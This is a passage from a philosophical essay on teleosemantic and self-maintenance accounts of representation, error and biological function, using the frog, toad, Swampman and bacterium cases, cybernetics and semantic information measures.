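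A consumer can also succeed when the signal is false. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way. Its thirst achieves its end, but its belief does not perform its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. In the terms used for the cold room, the behaviour succeeded even though the belief was inaccurate.

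Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, stress that a correlation holds across many cases, while a correspondence can hold in a single case. On their reading of Millikan, the receiver's function determines what the signal has to correspond to, and the sender has the function of producing signals that do correspond to it. This lets one signal be wrong whatever the statistics are. (Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that a signal which guides behaviour in this way thereby has truth conditions.)

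The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work from 2013 and 2017 in which Neander returns to the system that produces a representation. She says that sensory systems have response functions. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. Selection can favour a visual system for responding to a particular thing by going into a particular state, and that state then represents the thing. Selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to a combination of visible features, roughly being small, dark and moving. Things with these features were often nutritious, but selection can't have favoured sensitivity to nutritional value, because no frog's eye ever had it.

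The frog's visual system also responds to the light that an insect reflects. Neander handles this distality problem by identifying which response was the means to the other. Selection favoured responding to the light because that was a way of responding to the small dark thing, and not the other way round. Her theory, like Fodor's, relies on an asymmetry, but hers is in what explains the system's selection rather than in which law depends on the other.

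On Neander's account, then, the signal that the shadow set off was true if a shadow counts as something small, dark and moving. It is false when, for instance, something large and looming sets it off. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

These accounts also differ on when a signal is true by accident.

| What happens | If the signal means "food here" (Millikan, Papineau) | If it means "something small, dark and moving here" (Neander) |
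|---|---|---|
| A fly passes and the frog eats it | True | True |
| A small shadow crosses bare stone | False | True |
| A small shadow crosses a pale, motionless grub, and the frog gets the grub | True by accident | True |
| A brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand | False | False |
| An electrode sets off the signal in a blindfolded frog just as a fly comes within reach | True by accident | True by accident |

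Dretske's theory gives the answers in one column or the other, depending on which of these the signal has the function of indicating. Either way, the electrode's signal is true but indicates nothing, because it would have occurred even without the fly.

### Fly, food, or small dark moving thing?

In 1990 Fodor used the frog to argue that natural purposes don't solve the disjunction problem, though he had once hoped they would. Suppose that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. A frog that snaps at flies then also snaps at small dark moving things, with the same benefits. Its history therefore fits both descriptions of its detector's function, as detecting flies or as detecting small dark moving things. If the detector's content depends on which description we choose, it depends on us.

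The problem remains even if the two properties often occur separately. Neander imagines antelopes in which selection favours a new form of haemoglobin. It takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelopes climb higher, where they find better grass, stay healthier and leave more offspring. Each of these effects helps, so selection favours the haemoglobin for all of them. The frog's detector also has a chain of effects. It responds to small dark things, which helps the frog catch them, eat and stay alive.

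Neander picks out one link by asking what the producer was sensitive to, and Millikan by asking what the consumer needed. Both answers are definite and independent of anyone's wishes, but they conflict, and the history is the same whichever principle we apply. Nicholas Agar combines them, so that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Others accept some indeterminacy. Bergman (2021) compares it with ordinary vagueness and argues that it needn't spread to human beliefs.

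Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show what is wrong with looking only at benefits. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's account, the state means that no snorf are about and doesn't represent red. Yet if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will hurry towards it. Some kimu may never have seen a snorf and couldn't recognise one.

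Millikan accepts the result and says that a state needn't represent what causes it. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. That defence helps if we assign content to make behaviour look reasonable. But "red", the answer on Neander's account, seems better if the aim is to explain how vision works.

### Ewert's toads

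Neander supports her choice with research on toads by the German neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert. From the 1960s he and his colleagues moved dummies past common toads and counted how often the toads responded as if to prey or fled as if from an enemy. They varied the dummies' size, shape, speed, direction and brightness. A strip drew far more prey-catching responses when it moved along its long axis, as a worm does, than when it moved at right angles to it. Adding upright pieces to a horizontal bar also reduced the responses, and dummies that stayed still usually drew none.

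The researchers also recorded from single nerve cells. They found that moving shapes triggered responses in cells of the retina, the pretectum (a region just in front of the midbrain) and the optic tectum (a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes). But only one group in the tectum, the T5.2 cells, was selective in a way that matched the toads' behaviour, and even these cells responded to more than one configuration. When the researchers cut the connection between the pretectum and the tectum, cells in the tectum responded more strongly the larger the moving object was.

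*Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads* reports recordings from toads that were free to hunt. Worm-like objects activated the T5.2 cells best. The cells fired before and during the toad's turn towards its prey and before its snap, but fell silent during the snap. How strongly they fired also depended on the toad's motivation and attention. Damage to the pretectum abolished both the cells' and the toads' preference for worm-like shapes. The wiring is less certain, and Ewert has also set out evidence for a rival model in which three kinds of tectal cell, each linked to its own kind of retinal cell, send signals to the motor system along separate pathways.

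These experiments show that a toad's visual system responds to shape and movement, not to food as such, since the dummies had no food value. They also give Neander a clear case of misrepresentation in a toad whose damaged brain no longer distinguishes worm-like shapes from others. Millikan can accept all these findings, because she disagrees with Neander about whether the cause of a signal fixes its content, and no recording from a nerve cell could settle that. But the findings favour Neander if content is supposed to be what neuroscientists need to explain how toads see.

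Even on Neander's account, a system can be inaccurate without malfunctioning. In surroundings without texture, a toad can't tell a small moving object from a small still one whose image slides across its eye because the toad itself is moving. Either image can trigger an attempt to catch prey. If the signal means that something is moving, then a healthy toad that walks past a pebble on a plain floor misrepresents the pebble.

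### A duplicate with no history

If functions depend on a history of selection or learning, something without that history has no functions. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by accident and form a physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and greets his friends as Davidson would, but no selection or learning has shaped him. On a standard teleosemantic theory, his thoughts have no content, so he isn't wrong when he says on a dry day that it is raining. His heart has no function either, so a torn valve would not make it malfunction.

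Many people find it very hard to believe that Swampman's states lack content. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes philosophers who would reject any theory that denies content to the duplicate's states. The denial is even harder to believe if consciousness depends only on the present state of the body. Swampman can then have a sensation of red, and it presumably seems to him that something is red, which already looks like a state with content.

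Bence Nanay avoids the result by defining functions without reference to history. On his account, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes would help him survive, so they have functions at once. Critics have attacked this account heavily, and Nanay has to explain which of the many things that would help an organism are things its parts are supposed to do.

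Millikan and Neander hold that content depends on a history of selection, and they reject the intuition that Swampman, a duplicate of a person formed by accident, would have thoughts. They argue that anything in nature as intricate as an eye is a product of selection, so we have learned to infer functions from structure, and this habit misleads us when we imagine such an accident. They compare content with water, which people in 1700 could imagine not being H₂O, although no such water could exist. If content is historical by nature, a Swampman with thoughts may likewise seem possible without being so. Being someone's offspring also depends on history, which is why a perfect duplicate of your daughter wouldn't be your offspring.

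The comparison with water works only if we have evidence that history is the hidden nature of content, as chemists had evidence that water is H₂O. So the reply defends teleosemantics against the Swampman objection but gives no reason to accept it. Papineau goes further and concedes that Swampman might have thoughts, but says that teleosemantics concerns what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that a theory can't reduce content to selection while admitting that there could be content without it.

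### Can a whole species be wrong?

Haugeland thought biological functions don't account for a more ordinary sort of mistake. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, quotes his example. A species of bird evolves where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not, and it develops a mechanism for detecting and avoiding yellow butterflies. One day a healthy bird, in good light, rejects a rare yellow butterfly that is harmless. Haugeland says we have no grounds for claiming that the bird took it for a poisonous one. The bird's response can only mean what normally triggers it, which is a yellow butterfly, and this was one. Every other bird of the species would have done the same, and none of them would have been mistaken. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* describes the general difficulty as explaining how we could collectively misidentify something.

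Toribio replies that the bird does make a mistake, even though no part of it malfunctions. Its species came to use yellow as a sign of poison, but here the sign is misleading, and the bird goes hungry because its surroundings aren't as its behaviour requires. She compares the bird to a person who, because of an optical illusion, sees ten steps where there are twelve. The person misrepresents the steps and falls, even though their eyes and brain are working as they should.

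A consumer-based account supports Toribio's verdict. The signal's consumer is whatever makes the bird turn away, and its function is to keep poison out of the bird. Rejecting a butterfly performed that function only when the butterfly was poisonous, so the signal means "poisonous" and is false when the butterfly is harmless. Even if a thousand birds rejected harmless butterflies, all of them would be wrong.

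Haugeland's claim holds better against producer-based accounts. If the birds' visual systems have the function of responding to yellow, the signal means "yellow" and is true, so the bird has lost a meal without misrepresenting anything. He might also say that selection favoured the whole policy of avoiding yellow butterflies, including the occasional lost meal, which raises the indeterminacy problem again. On a consumer-based account, as with the vervets' false alarms, the lost meals were a drawback of the policy and didn't help to preserve it.

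Consumer-based accounts allow a whole species to be wrong at once, but not throughout its history. If no yellow butterfly had ever been poisonous, avoiding them would never have protected a bird from poison, and the signal couldn't have meant "poisonous". If only recent selection counts, the signal would also eventually lose this meaning if yellow butterflies became harmless.

Toribio thinks that something is still missing. She describes a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris and that Paris is larger than St Louis, and yet asserts that St Louis is larger than London. He can see for himself where his reasoning failed, and he should have done better. Nobody would say that of the bird. She calls the bird's case mindless misrepresentation and the logician's cognitive error, and argues that teleosemantics explains only the former. (Haugeland himself held that objective truth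 requires a kind of commitment that animals lack.)

In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Angela Mendelovici (2016) argues for the possibility of permanent error. A state reliably misrepresents a property if it occurs in the same circumstances each time and is false whenever an organism uses it to attribute that property to something. If nothing is really coloured, as some philosophers believe, then our experiences of red are always false. But they still occur reliably when we look at ripe tomatoes, help us find food, and persist from one generation to the next. Mendelovici calls such cases clean because falsity is the only thing wrong with the state.

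According to teleosemantics, a state cannot remain both false and useful indefinitely. The theory takes the content of a state from the conditions in which using it helped the system, so a state that occurs in those conditions is automatically true. If the environment changes, the state can be reliably false for a while. But if it is useful in the new conditions, selection will start to preserve it for that reason, and its content will change until it is true again.

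Mendelovici thinks this lets us prove too much too easily. To find out whether colours exist, we ought to examine tomatoes and the light they reflect. If teleosemantics is true, we need only establish that we represent colours and that doing so has been useful in the right way. She also thinks psychology may need clean cases. A feeling of heaviness is a good guide to what will be hard to lift, but leads people to expect the same thing to be hard to lift on the Moon. Perhaps the feeling represents heaviness as belonging to the object alone, and so has always misrepresented it.

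Marc Artiga, whom Mendelovici quotes, agrees that teleosemantics excludes these cases but doesn't see why that is a problem. According to the theory, a state represents whatever property explains the selection of the system that uses it, and a property can't have explained anything unless it existed. Mendelovici answers with the "I'm Psychic Theory", on which I imagine something if and only if it is true. Anyone who accepts this theory will find it trivial that whatever I imagine is true, but that doesn't make imagining things a good way to predict the future.

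Her reply shows that Artiga can't defend the consequence merely by restating the theory, but it doesn't show that the consequence is false. A defender could say that the feeling of heaviness correctly represents weight on Earth, and that the further belief about the Moon is the mistake. For colour, the defender could say that redness just is the property of surfaces that our ancestors' vision was useful for tracking. Some philosophers hold that view of colour for other reasons, but it is awkward for a theory of content to require it.

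### Learning and persistence

Nicholas Shea's 2018 account of representation widens the range of histories that can supply a function. A system has what he calls a task function when it produces an outcome, such as an animal's reaching food, that is robust and stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. It is stabilised if natural selection or individual learning has favoured the system's producing it, or if producing it has helped that same system survive. Shea also accepts design as an alternative to stabilisation.

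To have content, a system needs more than a task function. It must also produce the outcome through internal components that stand in useful relations to the environment. A component might correlate with a feature of the environment, or the relations among several components might match relations among things in the environment, as on a map. Shea doesn't require a separate producer and consumer, which suits densely interconnected brains.

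If a process can gain a function by helping an individual survive, Swampman has no functions at first but should begin to acquire them within days. If he finds food and eats it, the processes that guided him have helped keep him alive. Once he has functions, he can be wrong, but it is still odd that he couldn't be wrong on the first morning.

The requirement of robustness excludes some very simple systems. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely does. The household thermostat was designed for a purpose, but it responds only to the temperature of its strip, so by the same test it seems to have no task function. Adding a light sensor might give it one. Critics such as Michael Rescorla think this standard for representation is too low. It does seem strange that adding a second sensor could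 make a switch capable of error.

### More causes

A history of selection consists of causes too. We can describe how some animals lived because their hearts pumped well, and others died because theirs did not, without mentioning a purpose, a meaning or a rule. But the history includes facts that equations for the present system omit. A frog and an exact duplicate formed by chance in a swamp obey the same equations and snap at the same shadows, but only the frog's tongue exists because its ancestors caught food with theirs. We can use the history to pick out, from the many things a part does or might do, the effects that explain why such parts exist. We can then compare what the part does with those effects, and it can fall short even if nobody cares whether it does.

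These facts about the past don't cause anything now. A torn valve leaks because of the tear, and it would leak just as much in Swampman. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, concedes that selected functions lack the relevant causal power but argues that they still matter to physiologists' explanations of how complex bodies work.

*Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) defends the "statisticalist" view that natural selection is only a statistical summary of what happens to individual organisms, and that the real causes of adaptation lie in their development and activity. If so, it argues, a theory that explains content by treating selection as a cause loses its foundation. A defender of selected functions could reply that particular hearts still kept particular animals alive by pumping, whether or not selection is a further cause. But the defender would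 then have to define a function in terms of those individual facts, rather than as an effect for which selection favoured a trait.

It is also not obvious that every history of selection produces a standard. Waves wear away the soft pebbles on a beach, so the ones that remain are there because they are hard. If retention were enough, being hard would be their function, and a pebble that had begun to crumble would be malfunctioning, which almost nobody would say. A defender can add that the items must reproduce, or must belong to an organism that benefits from them. This would rule out pebbles while still including hearts, but it would also rule out the detector at the edge of the field, because its connections don't reproduce and it doesn't benefit from being right about horses.

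## Can a system succeed or fail without representing anything?

Selected functions depend on the past, but an older account of purpose depends only on what a system does now. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that some machines have purposes much as animals do, because they correct their course using the gap between their present state and a goal. Such a system can miss its goal even if none of its internal states is true or false.

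### Purpose as error correction

According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose as closing a gap.

The mechanism is negative feedback, in which part of a system's output returns to it as input and opposes departures from the goal. If a target-seeking torpedo drifts left, the signal from the target turns it right. Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that every machine is purposeful in this sense. A clock is built for a purpose, but its hands aren't moving toward any final condition.

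"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines a goal as a final condition in which the system reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A system can fail to reach that condition even if it receives every signal. The paper's example is a machine that chases a moving light. It turns too far, gets an even stronger signal to turn back, and swings more and more widely until it misses. The paper compares the machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

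It is harder to say which goal a system has. The thermostat's error signal is the gap between 20 °C and the temperature of its strip, so when the lamp warms the strip, the error is close to zero even though the household is still cold. A torpedo that steers by sound could likewise home in perfectly on a noisy decoy. Both devices have succeeded if their goal is to bring the error signal to zero, but if the goal is a warm room or a sunken ship, something other than the error signal must make that the goal.

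Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote only that purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, and they admitted that this was vague. They defended the notion by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to her mouth but not which muscles to contract, so they took her purpose to be a physiological fact rather than a matter of interpretation. That may be right about her, but it doesn't show that the torpedo has a purpose, because the torpedo doesn't decide anything.

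Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, revives a criticism that several continental philosophers made in the middle of the twentieth century. A goal has to be somebody's goal, and the purpose of an artefact comes from the person who makes or uses it. One could reply that the thermostat's set point is inside the thermostat, since it depends on where the contacts sit. But as the owner with the wine showed, the same switch can serve different targets. (Whether a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates is a separate question.)

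### Systems that keep themselves going

A standard belongs to the system itself only if meeting it makes a difference to the system and not just to its owner. In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) looks for such a difference in the way some things persist. An atom stays as it is unless something hits it hard enough, and it would last just as well sealed off from everything else. A candle flame would go out if it were sealed off, because it exists only while energy and matter flow through it. Physicists describe such a system as far from thermodynamic equilibrium.

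The flame also helps to keep itself going. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and vaporises, and the rising air carries off waste and draws in fresh oxygen. But if the wax runs out, the flame has no other way to keep going. Bickhard contrasts it with a bacterium that swims when it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles when heading towards less. Tumbling points it in a new direction, so it can try again. The bacterium keeps up its ability to maintain itself by changing what it does as conditions change.

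For Bickhard, an activity serves a function if it contributes to the persistence of a system like this. Suppose an experimenter replaces the sugar with a sweetener that sets off the same swimming but can't feed the bacterium. The bacterium swims up the gradient and starves. Its swimming has failed, and to say so we need to know only what swimming does for the bacterium and what the bacterium needs. We don't have to decide whether any molecule in it means "sugar". (Hutto and Myin call being directed at things in this way, without saying anything about them, Ur-intentionality.)

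The thermostat, by contrast, does not need to heat the room to continue existing. Its strip is stable in the way an atom is, and lasts as well at 17 °C as at 20 °C, so a cold room is a failure for the household rather than for the thermostat.

Many people will resist the idea that a flame can fail at anything. Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity: A Crucial Kind of Emergence*, accept that a flame isn't an agent but say that it has a stake in its own existence. Bickhard is more careful in his own paper, where he claims only that contributions count as functional relative to stability, not that stability is good. On that reading, the standard is a descriptive norm and gives nobody a reason to protect the flame.

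In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno set a stricter condition. They hold that a part has a function if it helps maintain an organisation that produces and maintains the part, and if that organisation has distinct parts that contribute in different ways. A heart meets this condition because it pumps blood through the body that produces and maintains it. Nothing in a flame has a function on this account, because a flame has no separate parts with different jobs.

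Like the view that functions are dispositions, this seems to leave a stopped heart with no function to fail at. Bickhard replies by distinguishing between serving a function and having one. A stopped heart no longer serves the function of pumping, but it still has that function because the other organs can work only if something pumps blood from where the heart is. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, extend the point to rates. The body depends on the heart pumping at a certain speed, and someone who hasn't breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster than someone who has, so an organ can fail by working too slowly without stopping.

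On this account, Swampman's heart has a function as soon as his other organs rely on it. Bickhard makes the same point using Millikan's example of a lion that springs into existence with no ancestors. He also argues that selected functions presuppose what they are meant to explain, because a new organ must already be useful before selection can favour it. A defender of selected functions could reply that selection requires only that some animals leave more offspring than others, which is an ordinary causal fact. But Bickhard is right that the first useful hearts did everything for their owners that later hearts did, and it is odd to say that none of them could have malfunctioned.

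### Failing before it is too late

If staying alive were the only standard, a bacterium could fail only by dying. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo added a capacity he calls adaptivity. Julian Kiverstein and colleagues quote his definition in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022). When an adaptive system is close to the boundary of viability, beyond which it would cease to exist, it can distinguish tendencies that take it towards the boundary from those that take it away. It acts on the difference, so that it turns back or slows down before it crosses.

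Suppose a bacterium loses one unit of energy a minute when swimming away from sugar, gains two a minute when swimming towards it, and dies when it has none left. Two bacteria each have 15 units and are swimming away. One tumbles and sets off towards the sugar, while the other stays on course. Both will still be alive in a few minutes, but on Di Paolo's account the second is already failing because it hasn't corrected a course that will kill it in 15 minutes.

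A bacterium may have to represent tendencies to distinguish them. Real bacteria distinguish them by comparing the current concentration around them with that of a few seconds ago, so they must keep some trace of the recent past. Perhaps that trace represents the earlier concentration. Even so, the second bacterium's failure consists in where it is heading and its lack of response. It would be failing in the same way if its trace were perfectly accurate and the fault lay in its motor.

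Bickhard himself holds that a bacterium can be wrong as well as fail, because by starting to swim it presupposes that it is somewhere swimming will help, and this presupposition is true or false. He calls this minimal representing. Allen and Bickhard use the example of a frog flicking its tongue to separate success and failure from truth and falsity. The flick succeeds or fails, and the frog's own body registers which, because the outcome either fits what the frog was ready for or doesn't. The frog also presupposes something about its surroundings, which is true or false.

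Bickhard's main argument for this step is that animals can learn from their mistakes only if they can detect them. If the content of a frog's signal depends on its ancestors' history, the frog has no access to that content and can't compare it with the world. But it can react to an empty mouth. This is a good reason to care about failures that a system can register, but it doesn't show that anything false preceded the failure. Swimming helps a bacterium only if there is sugar ahead, no poison in it and nothing nearby that eats bacteria. If the bacterium presupposes everything its success depends on, it presupposes all these conditions, just as the frog's signal might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". A flame needs oxygen too, but nobody thinks that a flame in a sealed jar has made a false presupposition. Bickhard would say that the flame has no options and anticipates nothing.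 Those are real differences, but one can accept that options and anticipation are part of what it takes for an activity to fail and still decline to call the bacterium's situation a falsehood.

### What a correlation is worth to a system

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, measure a system's dependence on its environment. They start with the correlation between the system and its surroundings, which they call syntactic information. Then they scramble the correlation and compare how well the system goes on to maintain its own existence with and without the scrambling. Correlations that the system needs to maintain itself count as semantic information.

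A hypothetical small creature has food to its left half the time and to its right the other half. An internal switch always matches the side the food is on, and the creature moves that way. Creatures that go to the food survive the week 90 per cent of the time. Those that went to the empty side would survive 10 per cent of the time, because a few would come across other food. Since the switch is never wrong, the actual survival rate is 90 per cent.

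To scramble the correlation, we keep food on each side half the time and the switch in each position half the time, but make the two independent. The switch now matches the food in half the cases:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.1 = 0.5$$

Survival falls from 90 to 50 per cent, so the correlation was worth 40 percentage points. In bits, it goes from 1 to 0.

Two more creatures with the same switch show why the bits alone are not enough. One has crossed wiring and always moves away from the food. The other ignores its switch and picks a side at random.

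| Creature | Information about the food | Survival | Survival after scrambling | Worth of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its switch | 1 bit | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Has crossed wiring | 1 bit | 10% | 50% | −40 points |
| Ignores its switch | 1 bit | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An observer could work out where the food is equally well from any of the three switches. But the correlation between switch and food keeps the first creature alive, harms the second and does nothing for the third. The person with prism glasses was in the same situation as the second creature.

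Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble only part of the correlation. Suppose the switch has four positions and also matches the colour of the food, which is red or green equally often. It now carries 2 bits. If we scramble its match with the colour but keep its match with the side, survival stays at 90 per cent, so only 1 of the 2 bits matters. They define a system's semantic information as the least correlation that such scrambling can leave while the system still does as well as it actually does.

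Their own measure of how well a system is doing is negative entropy, not a survival rate. Entropy is higher the more widely probability is spread over a system's possible states. Far more arrangements of a body's matter are dead than alive, so a population of creatures that are likely to die will tend to spread over many states. Using entropy means nobody has to list the states that count as alive.

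The method is meant for any physical system, living or not, so it is too broad to identify a system's own standard. Suppose a hundred cars are parked, half on hills with the handbrake on and half on level ground with it off. If we shuffle the brake settings at random, about 25 of the 50 cars on hills will have their brakes off and roll away. So the cars' survival depended on the correlation between brake setting and slope. But the drivers created that correlation, and a car does nothing to keep itself in existence. The method measures how much a correlation affects whether something lasts, but we still need an account like Bickhard's or Di Paolo's to determine when lasting is something a system can fail at.

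### Two pendulums on a beam

Hang two pendulum clocks from the same beam, and each will push very slightly on the other through the wood. After a while they swing together. In a simple model, φ is how far one is ahead of the other in its cycle, and the gap changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -c\,\sin\varphi$$

Suppose c is 0.1 per second and one clock starts half a radian ahead of the other, about 8 per cent of a cycle. After 30 seconds, the gap is about 0.025 radians, or 0.4 per cent of a cycle.

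The coupled pendulums adjust to each other, and the correction depends on the gap between them. When they swing together, each also has a definite correlation in time with another object. So they appear to meet Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of purposeful behaviour, although a single clock does not. But if somebody knocks one pendulum out of step, it seems wrong to say that it has failed at something. Rosenblueth and colleagues could say that nobody would interpret the clocks as aiming at synchrony, but then whether a system has a purpose depends on the interpreter.

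Self-maintenance gives a clearer answer. A clock is no worse off when it is out of step, and its pendulum would last just as well if it were stored alone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure gives the same result. If the clocks start in step at a random point in their cycle, each carries a lot of information about the other. Scrambling this information doesn't change how likely each clock is to be at any point in its cycle, either at the start or later, so the correlation has no value for either clock.

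Kiverstein and colleagues use pendulums to make a similar distinction within the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that Karl Friston developed for systems that hold together over time. Under it, we can describe such a system as minimising free energy, a quantity that measures the mismatch between the sensory states the system expects and those it encounters. "Expected" states, in this technical sense, are those that a system of that kind usually occupies, such as a blood temperature near 37 °C for a person or being under water for a fish.

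The pendulums fit this description too. Each one's swing affects the other's through the beam, so we can treat one as inferring the other's motion and reducing its free energy as they fall into step. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere active inference" and stress that it is only a description. The pendulums can't do anything to change how they are related. Calling a pendulum's inference inaccurate when it is out of step would only restate that it is out of step.

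They reserve the term "adaptive active inference" for systems that choose among possible sequences of actions by comparing the free energy each is expected to bring. A sequence scores well if it is likely to lead to outcomes the system prefers, or if it would reduce uncertainty about the surroundings. A hungry animal may therefore eat what is in front of it or go and look for something better. Their example is a simulated bacterium that Alexander Tschantz and colleagues built in 2020, which learned to find its way up a chemical gradient.

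In a simulation like this, however, the programmer can set the preferred outcomes, much as an owner sets a thermostat. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that most such models also specify in advance the sequences of actions the agent can choose from. Selecting actions by their expected results makes a system more flexible than a pendulum, but doesn't by itself make the standard of success the system's own. For that, Kiverstein and colleagues rely on the idea that living things and creatures with habits have needs that arise from how they keep themselves going.

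Researchers disagree about whether the mathematics can capture such needs. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues argue that it applies only where a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically, whereas an agent regulates this interaction in a way that its surroundings don't. Other critics say that organisms develop in open-ended ways, while a system that returns to its usual states keeps no trace of its history. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that some systems keep approaching stable patterns without ever settling into one, and that the framework might describe these. They concede that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the models.

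### Who decides what counts as viable?

The result depends on the period over which we choose to measure viability. After an hour, none of the creatures with the switch has starved, whether or not we have scrambled it, so the correlation adds nothing to viability. After a week it adds 40 points, and after a century it adds nothing again because all the creatures are dead. The result also depends on which system we choose, since a dividing tumour cell does well as a cell but badly as part of the patient.

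This doesn't make these standards depend on what anybody wants. Once we have asked about the tumour cell and the coming week, the answer is a fact about cells, and a doctor's wishes can't change it. In the cold room, by contrast, a change in what the owner wanted was enough to turn failure into success. But the theory lacks a reason to ask about one system and one stretch of time rather than another. Bickhard and the organisational theorists have part of an answer, since an organism makes and maintains its own parts and so marks itself off from its surroundings. But a cell and the body it belongs to both do this, so it doesn't tell us which of them to ask about.

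An organism can also succeed at something that does not keep it alive. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. By the standard of its own persistence the journey is a failure, yet a salmon that spawns has surely succeeded at something. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, reply that the organisation that maintains itself can extend across parents and offspring. Nahas instead says that an agent pursues a way of life, in which its many activities fit together over its life cycle. This describes the salmon better, but it is harder to determine what belongs to a salmon's way of life than whether the salmon is alive.

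Measuring degrees of viability helps answer the objection that only death is a clear failure. If the creature's switch matches the food 95 per cent of the time instead of always, survival drops from 90 to 86 per cent, and we can say that the creature is doing slightly worse. But doing worse isn't the same as doing something wrong, and a bacterium that could have taken a slightly better path has not obviously failed. Hardly anything would succeed if every departure from the best path counted as a failure. To count only some departures as failures, we need a threshold that the survival figures don't provide.

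Small mistakes are a further difficulty. A frog that snaps at a shadow wastes a little energy, which barely changes its chances of survival. A vervet that looks up at a false alarm loses a moment, but it loses just as much time when the alarm is true and the eagle flying past isn't hunting. Some errors even help. A woman who misreads a timetable may miss a train that crashes, but she was still wrong about when it left.

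### Habits as standards

A habit can persist or fade much as an organism can live or die, so habits may provide standards finer than survival. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a river that deepens its own bed. The more often someone does a thing, the stronger the connections in the nervous system and muscles that make her do it again, and she may also rearrange her surroundings to suit the habit. If she stops, these supports weaken. Something can therefore be bad for a habit without being bad for the body. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of smoking, where what sustains the habit may harm the smoker.

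Barandiaran and Rama think that a single habit resembles a parasite more than a subject, and that it isn't enough for a standard in the full sense. Such a standard arises when many habits depend on one another, so that performing one can strengthen or disrupt the rest. The network of habits has its own conditions for continuing, as a cell does. Some researchers hope to build robots with such habits, because this would avoid the difficult task of building a robot that grows and repairs its own body.

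For behaviour within such a network to have a goal, Barandiaran and Rama require the system to start an action in relation to the goal and adjust when something gets in the way, by compensating or trying another method. The system must also stop in a way that makes sense, for instance by moving on once it has succeeded or giving up when it can't. They treat an error as a lack of coordination, either within the pursuit of one goal or between several.

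Their main example is a mistake that Jean Piaget observed in infants. An infant finds a toy in place A several times, then watches somebody hide it in place B and reaches for A again. Nothing threatens her life, her arm works perfectly, and she even performs a well-practised habit well. But the reach conflicts with the goal of getting the toy, so we can call it a failure without deciding whether she believes the toy is at A.

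This standard is much finer than survival, but it raises a new worry. Suppose a man who always smokes before lunch starts to smoke after it. He may have lapsed from his habit or formed a new one, and if his habit is just whatever he keeps doing, nothing determines which. The same problem arose for a thermostat whose standard was whatever temperature the room settled at. In *Enactivism, action and normativity*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) use Wittgenstein's remarks about rules to criticise attempts like this one to explain norms without a social practice. Barandiaran and Rama can reply that a new habit still has to fit with the others, so the network limits how far any one habit can drift.

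However, the network doesn't limit what someone can be wrong about. A man may believe for fifty years that a battle took place in 1643 when it took place in 1644. His belief is false even though it doesn't shorten his life, disturb his habits or frustrate any of his goals.

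## Does successful regulation require an internal model?

A bacterium that swims toward artificial sweetener and starves has failed, and apparently we can say so without assuming that anything inside it means "sugar". But according to a well-known claim from cybernetics, anything that keeps a speed, a temperature or a body within limits must contain a model of what it controls. If that is true, every system that reliably succeeds already represents its surroundings, and success without representational content is impossible.

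The answer depends largely on what "model" means, and people use the word loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict how states change as things that researchers call "world models". A model is relevant to whether a system can get things wrong only if the model can be false. So we can ask whether a change in the world could make a regulator's model false without any change in the regulator, and whether the model belongs to the regulator or to somebody's interpretation of it.

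### Watt's governor

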